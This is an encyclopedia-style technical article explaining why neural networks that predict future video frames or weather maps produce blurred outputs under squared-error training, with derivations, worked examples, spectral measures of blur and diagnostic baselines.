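# Blurring in neural networks that predict future frames, and how it is countered

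## Predicting future frames, and what a blurred prediction looks like

Future frame prediction is the task of computing the next images in a sequence from the earlier ones. Each image, or frame, may be a picture from a video or a map with one value of rain, wind or temperature in each grid cell. Neural networks can learn the task from recorded sequences, and since about 2014 researchers have applied them to sports clips, street scenes, radar maps and global weather. Where the future is uncertain, their predictions are often too smooth, so that a face loses its features or a group of heavy showers becomes one wide patch of light rain. This loss of fine spatial detail compared with real frames is called blur, or smoothing.

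### The task

*A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Prediction* (Oprea, Martinez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) defines the task as taking a run of past frames $X_{t-n}, \dots, X_t$ and predicting the frames that follow, $\hat{Y}_{t+1}, \dots, \hat{Y}_{t+m}$. Each frame is an array of $w \times h \times c$ numbers, where $w$ is its width, $h$ its height and $c$ its number of channels, which is three for a colour picture. Recordings need no labelling, because the frames after any chosen point are the ones the network should predict.

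A weather map fits the same description, with more channels. In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) compare forecasting the atmosphere to predicting the next frame of a video, though with very large frames. NOAA, the US weather agency, runs an experimental version of GraphCast, a global forecasting network from Google DeepMind. This version outputs six variables at each of 13 levels of the atmosphere and five more at the surface, on a quarter-degree grid, or about 86 million numbers for each six-hour step. The input is about twice as large because it holds two successive states of the atmosphere.

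Forecasters call predicting rain over the next minutes and hours nowcasting. *Deep learning for precipitation nowcasting* (An, Oh and colleagues, 2024) puts the limit at six hours. The frames are usually radar maps. A weather radar typically delivers a new map every 6 to 10 minutes, according to *Convolutional LSTM Network* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2015), so a nowcast of one to six hours means predicting 6 to 60 frames. The time between the last observed frame and a predicted one is called the lead time.

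### How a network turns past frames into future ones

Many frame predictors consist of an encoder that condenses the input and a decoder that builds the output from the condensed version. A simple example is the rain network in Agrawal, Barrington and colleagues (2019), *Machine Learning for Precipitation Nowcasting from Radar Images*. Its input is seven radar maps, taken ten minutes apart, of a 256 km by 256 km area, with one value per square kilometre. It predicts a map of the same area one hour after the last input map.

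Both halves of the network are built mainly from convolutions. In a convolution, a small grid of weights, here 3 × 3, slides over the map, and at each position the network multiplies the values underneath by the weights and adds them up. One set of weights might give a large result at the edge of a rain area, and another in the middle of a heavy shower. Between convolutions, the encoder halves the map's width and height by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. Seven halvings reduce a grid 256 cells wide to 2 cells wide. Each remaining number summarises a large area, which helps the network predict where a rain system is heading, but the exact position of small features is lost. The decoder then doubles the grid seven times, with more convolutions after each doubling, to return it to full size. Skip connections carry detail directly from the encoder to the decoder.

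Other networks take in frames one at a time and update an internal memory with each. Shi and colleagues introduced the ConvLSTM, which stores this memory as a grid and updates each cell using its neighbours and the new frame. One stack of ConvLSTM layers encodes the past frames into a memory state, and a second stack starts from a copy of that state and predicts the future frames.

Training also needs a measure of how wrong an output is. A loss function provides one: it compares the predicted frame with the real frame and returns a single number, which the training procedure lowers by adjusting the weights a little at a time over many examples. The common choice for images is mean squared error (MSE),

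$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted value of pixel $i$, $y_i$ the real value and $N$ the number of pixels. The formula scores every pixel separately. No term in it depends on whether the picture as a whole resembles a real one.

Agrawal and colleagues' network estimates whether the rain at each pixel will exceed each of three rates, rather than predicting the expected amount. They point out that a certain shower of 1 mm and a one-in-ten chance of a 10 mm thunderstorm have the same expected value, but people would act quite differently on the two. They compared the network with persistence, the forecast that the rain in an hour will be exactly the same as it is now. Persistence requires no computation, yet they describe it as "surprisingly difficult to outperform". The equivalent in video is copying the last frame.

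### One step at a time, or several at once

A network that outputs one frame can still predict many. Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, trained a network $G$ to compute the fifth frame of a clip from the first four. To reach the sixth, they dropped the oldest frame and put the prediction in at the end:

$$\hat{x}_5 = G(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4), \qquad \hat{x}_6 = G(x_2, x_3, x_4, \hat{x}_5).$$

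Repeating this step is called a rollout. The alternative is to output all the future frames together, and the same group also trained networks that take eight frames and return the next eight at once. These networks predicted the later frames better and the earlier frames worse than rollouts did. They were also smaller, which may account for some of the difference.

Global weather networks mostly use rollouts. With GraphCast's six-hour step, a ten-day forecast takes 40 passes through the network, and from the third pass on the input consists entirely of the network's own output. Any detail missing from the first predicted frame is also missing from the input to the second. Hou and Wang (2026), in *VistaCast*, name smoothing and the build-up of errors over a rollout as the two main obstacles to forecasting several weeks ahead. One response to the build-up of errors is to take longer steps.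 The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) announced in *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) that its new six-week model advances 24 hours at a time, compared with six for its medium-range model, so it reaches week six in about 40 steps.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Oprea and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of predicting future frames with a black square that starts to move in a random direction. From a single frame, every direction is equally likely. Two frames show which way the square is moving, which is enough to predict its path if nothing disturbs it. Real scenes are rarely this predictable, however many past frames the network receives.

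Some of the information needed to predict a frame is out of view. The survey *World Models* (2026) gives the example of a pixel behind a moving object, which could take many different values once the object has passed. Information can also lie beyond the edge of the picture. Agrawal and colleagues split the United States into separate tiles, so when rain lay close to a tile's border, the network had no information about where it had come from. In one of their examples, the network did not adequately predict the rain in the southeast corner.

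People add another kind of uncertainty. In a street scene that Oprea and colleagues discuss, a pedestrian steps out from behind a white car and an automated vehicle has to decide whether to brake. The pedestrian's posture gives some clue about whether he will clear the road in time, but his intention isn't visible in the pixels. The white car is easier to predict because most of its motion follows from what it was already doing.

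Weather is hard to predict mainly because the atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences in its present state grow into large ones later. ECMWF estimates that most of the information in the starting state is lost after about two weeks. Individual showers become unpredictable far sooner.

The observations are also imperfect. A radar measures the strength of an echo, $Z$, and forecasters convert it to a rain rate $R$ with a relation of the form $Z = aR^b$. The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted to data and vary with the type of precipitation, so the same echo can correspond to different amounts of rain. Satellites cover more ground, but they mostly observe clouds and measure rain only indirectly. Srivastava, Mansimov and Salakhutdinov (2015) point out in *Unsupervised Learning of Video Representations using LSTMs* that even in a fully deterministic universe, the input would not contain everything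 needed to predict the future. Better observations can therefore reduce the uncertainty but not eliminate it.

A deterministic model predicts a single picture for each input, however many futures are possible. Under squared error, the best single picture is the average of the possible ones.

### What the blur looks like

Srivastava and colleagues trained their networks on artificial videos of two handwritten digits drifting around a 64 × 64 pixel square and bouncing off its sides. The network received ten frames and learned to predict the next ten. When they ran it for a hundred frames, the digits turned into blobs after about the first 15, though the blobs still moved plausibly. The loss was cross-entropy, which, like squared error, scores each pixel separately, so the effect is not limited to squared error. With squared error and real footage (tiny patches of people in action, 16 frames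 in and 13 to predict), the predictions were very blurry from the start. The network's reconstructions of the 16 input frames were also very blurry, but became much sharper when the group doubled the number of units. Reproducing a known frame involves no uncertainty, so some of the blur must have come from the network's limited size.

The rain example is from 24 June 2019, when intense showers were coming ashore over Fife in eastern Scotland. *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar* (Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues, 2021) used it to compare several nowcasting methods, including a U-Net, the encoder-decoder type that Agrawal and colleagues had also used. The U-Net put the rain in roughly the right places, but it spread the rain over too large an area, missed its intensity and showed no small-scale structure. Over the whole of 2019, the U-Net's nowcasts, on a 1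 km grid, had only as much variation 30 minutes ahead as radar maps averaged to 8 km blocks. At 90 minutes, the equivalent block was 32 km wide.

Blur in a predicted frame is easy to confuse with blur from the camera. An object that moves while the shutter is open leaves a streak, and a badly focused lens softens the picture. This camera blur appears in both the input frames and the real next frame, so a network that reproduces it has predicted correctly. Prediction blur appears even when the input frames and the real future frames are sharp. It tends to grow as the network predicts further ahead, and it is concentrated in the parts of the picture whose future is uncertain, while a still background can stay crisp.

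Comparing a prediction with the real frame for the same moment shows whether the prediction is blurred. The data may also have been softened before training. Shi and colleagues smoothed their radar maps with a disk-shaped filter and shrank them from 330 × 330 to 100 × 100 pixels, so even a perfect prediction of those maps would look soft beside the original radar picture.

### From soft video to smooth weather

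Researchers noticed the problem almost as soon as they trained networks on natural video. In December 2014, Ranzato, Szlam and colleagues wrote in *Video (language) modeling* that squared error "responds to uncertainty with linear blurring". When they trained a network with squared error, its error was only 20% lower than that of copying the last frame, and they noted that a network can get a fairly low error by merely blurring that frame. They then trained a network to choose from a dictionary of 10,000 small image patches instead. Its pictures were still somewhat soft, but this softness came from averaging 64 shifted versions of each prediction to hide the seams between patches.

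Two influential papers from 2015 explained blur differently. Shi and colleagues used their ConvLSTM to predict Hong Kong radar maps up to 90 minutes ahead, and it outperformed ROVER, the Hong Kong Observatory's method of moving existing rain along its current path. ROVER's maps were sharper, but about 30% of the rain it forecast did not fall, compared with about 20% for the network. Shi and colleagues attributed the network's blur to the "inherent uncertainties of the task" and did not treat it as a defect to repair. In November, Mathieu and colleagues attributed blur to the loss function. They scored predictions in the moving parts of 378 test clips by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as squared error falls. Their network trained with squared error scored 27.6 on the next frame and 22.5 on the one after, while copying the last frame scored 28.6 and 26.3. The network therefore did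 worse than copying on a measure based on the error it was trained to minimise, though it had trained on different footage, which may explain some of the gap.

Weather networks had the same problem on a larger scale. In 2023 GraphCast, FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather matched or beat ECMWF's physics-based forecasts at lead times of up to ten days, but their fields were too smooth. Subich and colleagues show a GraphCast forecast of the winter storm Eunice, made three and a half days before 18 February 2022, in which the storm is too weak and its winds lack detail. *Data-driven ensemble forecasting with the AIFS*, by Alexe, Lang and colleagues, reports that training ECMWF's own network to minimise squared error up to 72 hours ahead "leads to excessive smoothing". ECMWF put that deterministic network into operation in February 2025 and followed it in July with an ensemble version that produces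 51 different forecasts at a time (ECMWF, 2025).

In 2026, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* generates photorealistic worlds that a user can explore in real time, and ECMWF runs its deterministic and ensemble networks side by side. Hou and Wang, writing in November, still list blurred spatial structures and a failure to predict extreme events as drawbacks of training a deterministic weather model on squared error.

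## Why squared error gives a smoothed frame

Each training example contains only one future, the one that a camera or radar recorded. Across many examples, though, nearly identical inputs are followed by different futures, and a deterministic model has to produce almost the same output for all of them. The output that minimises expected squared error is the conditional mean, which is the average of all the futures that could follow the observed frames, weighted by their probability.

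### The conditional mean has the lowest squared error

The proof takes a few lines for a single pixel. Let $X$ be the observed frames, $Y$ the pixel's future value, $f$ the network's prediction and $m = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ the conditional mean. Splitting the error $f - Y$ into $f - m$ and $m - Y$, squaring it and averaging over the possible futures gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-Y)^2 \mid X] = (f-m)^2 + 2(f-m)\,\mathbb{E}[m-Y \mid X] + \mathbb{E}[(m-Y)^2 \mid X].$$

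For a given input, $f$ and $m$ are fixed numbers and $Y$ averages to $m$, so $\mathbb{E}[m-Y \mid X]$ is zero and the cross term drops out:

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-Y)^2 \mid X] = (f-m)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X).$$

The variance is the same whatever the network predicts. Only $(f-m)^2$ depends on the prediction, and it is zero when $f = m$ and positive otherwise.

*Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes the variance as "a floor no admissible forecast can get under", where an admissible forecast uses only information available at forecast time. If part of the future has leaked into the input, the prediction can correlate with the part of $Y$ that should have been unpredictable. The cross term is then no longer zero and can be positive or negative, so the error can fall below the floor.

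The squared error of a whole frame is the sum of one such expression per pixel, so the best frame has every pixel at its own conditional mean. Weighting the terms doesn't change this. GraphCast's loss, for example, gives some atmospheric variables and levels more weight than others, but each term is still lowest at the same value. The proof also holds for values other than pixels. *VFMF* (2025) applies the same reasoning to networks that predict the internal features of a pretrained vision network instead of the picture. Those predictions are also over-smooth, and they get smoother when the network sees fewer past frames or predicts further ahead.

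Goroshin, Mathieu and LeCun (2015) tested the averaging directly in *Learning to Linearize Under Uncertainty*. They made short 32 × 32 pixel videos of rotating objects and trained a network to predict the third frame from the first two. Half of the sequences showed the object at 0, 20 and 40 degrees, and the other half showed it at 0, 20 and 60 degrees. The first two frames gave no clue to which third frame would follow, and the network's predictions were blurred. The group then added three numbers to the network's internal code, which the training procedure set for each example using the real third frame. This restored some of the sharpness. The rest of the network was the same, so at least that part of the blur must have come from uncertainty about which third frame would follow.

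This kind of blur can interfere with uses of a predictor where the look of its pictures doesn't matter. *Taming generative video models for zero-shot optical flow extraction* (2025) describes tracking motion by adding a small mark to one frame and finding where it appears in the predicted next frame. When the network was trained on squared error, the mark was harder to see at its destination because the prediction there was blurry.

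### A bright dot in one of four pixels

In a small example, a bright dot of value 1 is equally likely to appear in any one of four pixels, and the other three pixels will be 0. The table gives the expected error, summed over the four pixels, for three predictions.

| Prediction | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Full brightness in one pixel | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Blank frame | 1 | 1 |
| Quarter brightness in all four pixels | 0.75 | 1.5 |

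If a dot of brightness 1 is equally likely to appear in any of four otherwise dark pixels, a prediction that puts full brightness in one pixel is exactly right a quarter of the time. Otherwise its squared error is 2, which is 1 for the pixel that should have been dark and 1 for the pixel that should have been bright, so its average error is 1.5. A blank frame always has an error of 1. Predicting a brightness of 0.25 in every pixel gives an error of $0.75^2 = 0.5625$ at the pixel where the dot appears and $3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875$ across the others, or 0.75 in total. This uniform frame has the lowest average squared error of the three, although it looks like none of the four frames that could occur.

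If the dot lands on a given pixel with probability $p$, predicting it there at full brightness gives an expected squared error of $2(1-p)$. This is lower than the blank frame's error of 1 only when $p$ is more than one half. Even then, the best value for that pixel is $p$ rather than 1.

As uncertain events accumulate, the average frame can contain more copies of an object, each fainter. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) uses artificial videos of two shapes in a box. Whenever a shape hits a wall, it either bounces off normally or reverses its velocity, with equal probability. After three collisions, a shape can have taken eight different paths. If these end in eight separate places, the average frame contains eight copies of the shape, each with an eighth of its original contrast with the background.

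### Absolute error gives the median

Squared error is the most popular score for single-valued forecasts in academic work, followed by absolute error, according to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009). Absolute error leads to the median of the possible values rather than the average. Raising a prediction slightly increases the error in every future where the real value is lower, and reduces it by the same amount in every future where the real value is higher. These effects balance when half the probability is on each side.

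In the dot example, each pixel is dark in three futures out of four, so its median is 0 and the blank frame has the lowest absolute error, 1. Any small object whose position is uncertain can disappear in this way. If one pixel had a 60% chance of receiving the dot, its median would be 1, so the best prediction under absolute error would show the dot there at full brightness, compared with 0.6 under squared error.

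The median is often somewhat sharper than the mean. Suppose a wall's edge will lie somewhere within a strip ten pixels wide. The average over the possible positions is a gradual ramp from dark to light across the strip, while the pixel-by-pixel median is a sharp edge in the middle. But the median is computed separately for each pixel, so neighbouring pixels can have values from different futures, and fine texture is still lost. When a pixel has only two equally likely values, every prediction between them has the same average absolute error, so the loss doesn't favour either real value over the midpoint. Mathieu and colleagues therefore expected absolute error to reduce the blur without removing it.

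*Frozen Flows Forget* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which the lowest pixel error came from a family of model versions that produced less motion. The model receives a picture of a robot arm and some objects, along with a picture of the goal, and predicts 64 steps in between. On the five hardest recordings, one family of versions included the lowest absolute pixel error, 13.52, and its total frame-to-frame change was between 19 and 31. Versions of the group's main method had errors of 13.68 to 13.91 and moved about twice as much, with a total change between 41 and 64. Chen and colleagues had set a separate target for the timing of motion before training, because they would have chosen the stiller model if they had used pixel error alone. They attribute the result to the model predicting the average of the possible next frames, which is blurry and nearly static. Strictly,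 the median minimizes absolute error, but the effect is much the same, because a pixel that the arm covers in fewer than half of the possible futures gets the background as its median.

The right score therefore depends on what the prediction is meant to be. In a comparison of forecasts of infectious disease counts in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018), a naive method beat a statistical model under absolute error. This comparison put the model at a disadvantage because its forecasts were optimal for squared error.

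### Spread and correlation

The result can also be put in terms of how much a prediction varies, which makes it easier to apply to weather maps. Subich and colleagues consider a single variable, measured as its departure from the long-term average and scaled so that its spread (standard deviation) is 1. The prediction $x$ has spread $s$, and its correlation with the real value $y$ is $r$. The average of $x^2$ is then $s^2$, the average of $y^2$ is 1 and the average of $xy$ is $sr$, so multiplying out the square gives

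$$\mathbb{E}[(x-y)^2] = s^2 + 1 - 2sr = (s-r)^2 + 1 - r^2.$$

For a fixed correlation $r$ between the prediction and the real value, squared error is lowest when $s$, the ratio of the prediction's standard deviation to the real value's, equals $r$. A perfect prediction has $s = r = 1$, but if the real value is only partly predictable, $r$ is below 1 and the best prediction varies less than the real value does.

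Correlation depends on how much the network has learned and how predictable the variable is. Spread is much easier to change, because multiplying every prediction by a constant changes $s$ but not $r$. A forecast with a realistic spread of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 has an expected error of 1, the same as a forecast that always gives the long-term average. Halving all its departures from that average reduces the error to 0.75, a 25% improvement, even though the forecast contains no new information. With a correlation of 0.9, shrinking the departures by 10% minimizes the error, but only reduces it from 0.20 to 0.19.

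This makes it hard to tell from squared error alone whether a smooth model is more skilful than a sharp one. GraphCast's developers ran extra comparisons with what they called optimal blurring to show that their network's advantage over physics-based forecasts did not come just from its smoothness.

Subich and colleagues then show that the same rule holds separately at every scale. A map can be written as a sum of waves. A wave's wavenumber is the number of times it fits across the domain, so high wavenumbers mean fine detail. Squared error over the map equals the sum of the squared errors over the waves. At each wavenumber, the amplitude ratio replaces $s$ and the coherence replaces $r$. The amplitude ratio is the square root of predicted power over true power, and the coherence is the correlation between prediction and truth at that wavenumber. The loss is lowest when the two are equal.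 The researchers tracked both quantities for temperature waves about 400 km long while training a coarser version of GraphCast. After a rapid initial adjustment, the amplitude ratio stayed close to the coherence, first falling and then partly recovering as the network learned to predict those waves.

### Why fine detail goes first

Suppose a forecast gets a wave's shape and strength exactly right but is unsure of its position. The position error $\delta$ follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with spread $d$, and the wavelength is $L$. Averaging the wave over all its possible positions gives

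$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\cos\frac{2\pi(x-\delta)}{L}\right] = e^{-(2\pi d/L)^2/2}\,\cos\frac{2\pi x}{L}.$$

The average is the same wave with a smaller amplitude, and the fraction of the amplitude that remains depends only on $d/L$. With a position uncertainty of 50 km, a 1,000 km wave keeps 0.95 of its amplitude, a 200 km wave keeps 0.29, and a 100 km wave keeps 0.007.

A real rain map contains waves of all these lengths. Averaging preserves the broad shape of a rain system but smooths away the individual showers inside it. If everything in the map shifts together, the average is exactly the real map after a Gaussian blur with a 50 km spread. In the atmosphere, the strength and shape of features are also uncertain, which reduces the amplitudes further.

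By the same formula, blur grows with lead time because the position becomes less certain. When the uncertainty doubles from 50 to 100 km, waves of 400 km keep 0.29 of their amplitude, as waves of 200 km did before, while waves of 1,000 km still keep 0.82.

### The double penalty

Weather forecasters knew this problem from scoring forecasts before anyone trained a network on it. *Verifying high-resolution forecasts* (Haiden and Lledó, 2023) describes a forecast that correctly predicts heavy rain but places it slightly off its true location. A score that compares the maps point by point counts one error where the rain fell but wasn't forecast and another where it was forecast but didn't fall, which is called the double penalty. The forecast gets twice the error of one with no rain at all, even though it would be far more useful to someone issuing a warning. Similarly, in the dot example, a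 misplaced dot gave an error of 2 and a blank frame gave an error of 1.

The double penalty is one reason why a finer model can look worse than a coarse one. JWGFVR's *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?* compares two forecasts of a blob of rain observed in one grid box. One puts the blob in the wrong box, and the other spreads the same total evenly over four boxes. If the blob has a value of 1, the misplaced forecast has a summed squared error of 2, 1 for each wrong box. The smooth forecast has an error of 0.75 if its four boxes include the right one, and 1.25 if they don't. One way around this is to measure displacement separately. Hoffman et al. (1995), in *Distortion Representation of Forecast Errors*, split forecast error into displacement, amplitude and residual parts. The displacement part is the error that disappears when the forecast is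 moved to its best fit.

How severe the penalty is depends on the size of the feature. Take a wave of amplitude $A$ and a forecast of the same wave, displaced by a distance $\delta$. The squared error averaged over a wavelength is

$$A^2\left[1 - \cos\frac{2\pi\delta}{L}\right],$$

and a flat map with no wave has an error of $A^2/2$. The displaced wave is worse than the flat map as soon as the cosine drops below one half, which happens at a displacement of one sixth of a wavelength. Half a wavelength might seem the natural limit, but that is where the error reaches its maximum, with every crest on top of a trough and an error four times that of the flat map. Beyond five sixths of a wavelength the next crest comes into line and the wave beats the flat map again. An isolated storm has no next crest to help it.

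The table applies both formulas to a distance of 50 km, which is the spread of the uncertain position in the middle column and the actual displacement of a full-strength wave in the right-hand column.

| Wavelength | Amplitude left in the average | Error of the displaced wave, relative to a flat map |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| 300 km | 0.58 | 1 |
| 200 km | 0.29 | 2 |
| 100 km | 0.007 | 4 |

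A position error of 50 km hardly matters for a large weather system, but it can give a forecast line of showers a larger squared error than forecasting none. The correlation between a wave and its displaced copy is $\cos(2\pi\delta/L)$, where $\delta$ is the displacement and $L$ the wavelength. A displacement of one sixth of a wavelength therefore gives $r = 0.5$, the correlation at which the forecast with realistic spread did no better than the long-term average.

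Training can also settle on a weakened wave, between full strength and none. For the 200 km wave with an uncertain position, a full-strength wave at the most likely position has an expected squared error of $0.71A^2$, and a flat map has $0.50A^2$. The lowest possible error is $0.46A^2$, which comes from a wave at 0.29 times full strength. A human forecaster can ignore a bad score and look at the neighbouring grid points, but training by squared error pushes the network towards the weakened wave.

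### The missing power equals the unpredictable variance

The size of the loss at each wavenumber follows from the law of total variance. Let $a$ be the size of one wave in the real frame, again as a departure from its long-term average. Its variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[a \mid X]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid X)\big].$$

The left-hand side is the power of the wave in real frames. Since the best frame contains each wave at its conditional mean, $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[a \mid X])$ is the power of the wave in that frame. At every wavenumber, the power missing from the best frame is therefore exactly $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid X)]$, the variance that cannot be predicted from the observed frames. For the 200 km wave above, the best prediction keeps $0.29^2$, or about 8%, of the power.

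This argument doesn't depend on the network. A convolutional network, a ConvLSTM and a transformer trained on the same frames with squared error all have the same optimum, with the same power missing. A network that retains more power than the optimum at some wavenumber has a higher squared error there. The architecture affects how close training gets to the optimum, and a network that is too small can add more blur, as in the soft reconstructions of Srivastava and colleagues. Once a network is near the optimum, a better architecture can't restore the missing power. That takes more informative input, a different loss or a model that generates several futures.

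Predictions are also less blurred when the target is less uncertain. *AICON* (2026) describes a global weather network trained on squared error with steps of only three hours and no training on rollouts, so each target map is close in time to the input and most of its detail is still predictable. Partly for this reason, and partly because of high-resolution training data, the network's maps are less blurry than those of other deterministic networks trained mainly on ECMWF's ERA5 archive with a squared error loss. They still have less fine-scale variability than the maps of the physics-based model ICON. At scales of up to a few hundred kilometres, their variability in wind, temperature and humidity falls during the first 24 hours, while ICON's rises. The network's pressure field instead has fine-scale noise that grows with lead time.

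### Blur that fades again

The blur doesn't have to grow steadily, because it depends on what is uncertain at each moment. Oliu, Selva and Escalera (2017), in *Folded Recurrent Neural Networks for Future Video Prediction*, trained a recurrent network to predict ten frames from the previous ten. In one clip of a woman standing up, her upper body blurs in the middle of the movement and sharpens again as she reaches an upright position. Oliu and colleagues explain that her pace and the tilt of her body could vary during the movement, but her final pose was much easier to predict.

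The network was trained with absolute error, so its predictions tended toward medians rather than means, but uncertain pixels still blurred. The picture could recover more easily because the network does not take its own predicted frames as input, so a blurred frame halfway through the movement did not become the starting point for the next one.

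## Measuring blur and finding its cause

A blurred prediction can have at least three causes. The network may be averaging over possible futures, which squared error encourages; it may be losing detail between its input and its output; or a rollout may be smoothing the picture a little more at every step. Each cause needs a different remedy, but total squared error doesn't identify the cause, because the frame with the lowest expected error is blurred when the future is uncertain. Finding the cause requires measures that respond to blur, and each of these misses some things.

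### Scores for whole frames and clips

The usual score for predicted video is peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where $M$ is the largest value a pixel can take. Halving the squared error adds about 3 decibels. Since PSNR depends on nothing but squared error, it favours the same smooth frames. In the example of a bright dot in one of four pixels, a frame with the dot in the wrong pixel scores 3.0, a blank frame 6.0 and the uniform grey frame 7.3.

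The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches instead of single pixels. For each patch it multiplies three terms, which compare average brightness, contrast and pattern. Without the small constants that keep the denominators away from zero, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x\sigma_y},$$

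where $\mu$ is a patch's mean, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance of the two patches. Identical patches score 1. If the brightness is right, the real patch has a spread of 1 and the prediction has spread $s$ and correlation $r$ with it, SSIM reduces to $2sr/(1+s^2)$. For a positive correlation this is highest at $s = 1$, whereas squared error is lowest at $s = r$. With a correlation of 0.6, a patch with the full contrast scores 0.60 and one with the contrast that minimises squared error scores 0.53.

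SSIM still depends on position. In *Measuring Sharpness of AI-Generated Meteorological Imagery*, Ebert-Uphoff, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025) moved a blob to another part of an otherwise empty image and compared the result with the original. SSIM showed large differences at both the old and new locations, so the double penalty applies to it too.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two images by passing both through a network trained to classify photographs. The score is a weighted sum of the squared differences between the network's internal features for the two images, so a lower score means greater similarity. The weights are fitted to people's judgments of which of two distorted images looks more like an original. Blur usually raises the score noticeably because many of the features respond to edges and texture. However, the score has no physical unit, and features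 learned from photographs may not suit a map of humidity.

Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) compares collections of clips. A network trained to recognise actions turns every real clip and every predicted clip into a list of features. The distance is then

$$\mathrm{FVD} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_p\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_p-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_p)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the features for real ($r$) and predicted ($p$) clips. Blurred clips have unusual features and increase the distance. But the formula never pairs a prediction with the clip that really followed. Shuffling the predictions among the inputs would leave FVD unchanged, although almost every prediction would then be wrong.

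### Sharpness without a matching position

A simpler approach is to measure how abruptly the values in a picture change. The mean gradient magnitude combines the horizontal and vertical differences at each pixel into one length and averages these lengths over the picture. It needs only one image, so putting a sharp shower in the wrong place doesn't lower the score. Turning the picture by 90 degrees doesn't change the value.

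Intensity and noise can both mislead a sharpness measure based on gradients. Halving every pixel value also halves every gradient, so a less intense forecast scores as less sharp. Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues compared a 48-hour GraphCast rain forecast for a flash flood with the forecast from GFS, the US weather service's physics-based model. GraphCast's heaviest rain was about a third of GFS's, and they attribute much of its apparent lack of sharpness to the lower intensity. When they added random noise to a satellite picture of a cloud, every sharpness measure they tested went up, although few people would call the noisy picture sharper.

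Raw gradient values are also hard to interpret. To give them a common scale, the group proposes the Gaussian Blur Equivalent, the amount of blur that makes the real frame only as sharp as the prediction. They applied this to GREMLIN, a network that estimates radar maps from satellite images. Its blur was equivalent to a Gaussian width of about 2 to 2.5 by gradient measures, but only 0.5 to 1 by spectral measures. The real radar maps contained considerable noise, which made them look sharper than the weather they recorded, so the network should not have matched all of their sharpness.

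### Measures for each scale

Splitting a frame into waves shows which sizes of detail are missing. For a flat image the tool is the Fourier transform, and for a global map it is spherical harmonics, the equivalent set of waves on a sphere. Let $a_x(k,l)$ be the coefficient of one wave in the prediction and $a_y(k,l)$ its coefficient in the real frame. Here $k$ is the wavenumber and $l$ distinguishes waves that share a wavenumber but have different patterns. The power spectrum $P$, the amplitude ratio $A$ and the coherence $C$ are

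$$P_x(k)=\sum_l |a_x(k,l)|^2, \qquad A(k)=\sqrt{\frac{P_x(k)}{P_y(k)}}, \qquad C(k)=\frac{\sum_l \mathrm{Re}\,[a_x(k,l)\,a_y^*(k,l)]}{\sqrt{P_x(k)\,P_y(k)}},$$

where $\mathrm{Re}$ takes the real part and the star marks the complex conjugate. On a global map, the wavelength is roughly 40,000 km divided by the wavenumber. Many papers plot the power ratio, which is $A^2$. A power ratio of 0.5 is an amplitude ratio of 0.71, so it matters which of them a graph shows.

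The power spectrum and the amplitude ratio contain no information about position. Shifting a flat image sideways with wraparound leaves both unchanged, and random noise of the right strength at each scale can make both look perfect. Coherence doesn't depend on the overall strength at each scale. A Gaussian blur multiplies all waves of one wavenumber by the same factor, which cancels in the formula for $C$, so blurring a forecast doesn't change its coherence. Coherence therefore has to be read together with the power spectrum or the amplitude ratio.

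Effective resolution is the smallest wavelength at which a model still shows realistic variability, as judged by the amplitude ratio. Subich and colleagues set the threshold at a ratio of 0.87, where a model has lost 25% of its power, and called this choice somewhat arbitrary. By that definition, GraphCast's five-day forecasts have an effective resolution of about 1,250 km, although its grid points are about 28 km apart. Effective resolution does not show whether the fine detail in a forecast is correct.

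### Step 1: compare with copying the last frame

The first check is whether the network predicts with lower squared error than copying the last observed frame. The conditional mean has the lowest expected squared error of any function of the input, including copying. If a network does worse than copying on data like its training data, it is short of that minimum, and averaging over futures can't be the whole explanation for the blur. More likely causes are insufficient training, a network that can't preserve detail, or a fault in the data.

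A network can beat copying without having learned much about motion. As the previous section showed, shrinking a forecast's departures from the long-term average can lower its error without adding information, and this also works on a copied frame. If the copy has a correlation of $r$ with the real frame, the best damping reduces its error by a fraction $(1-r)/2$, which is 20% at a correlation of 0.6. A network that beats copying by 20%, as Ranzato and colleagues' did in 2014, may therefore have learned little about motion. The damped copy is a stricter baseline, and damping each wavenumber separately makes it stricter still.

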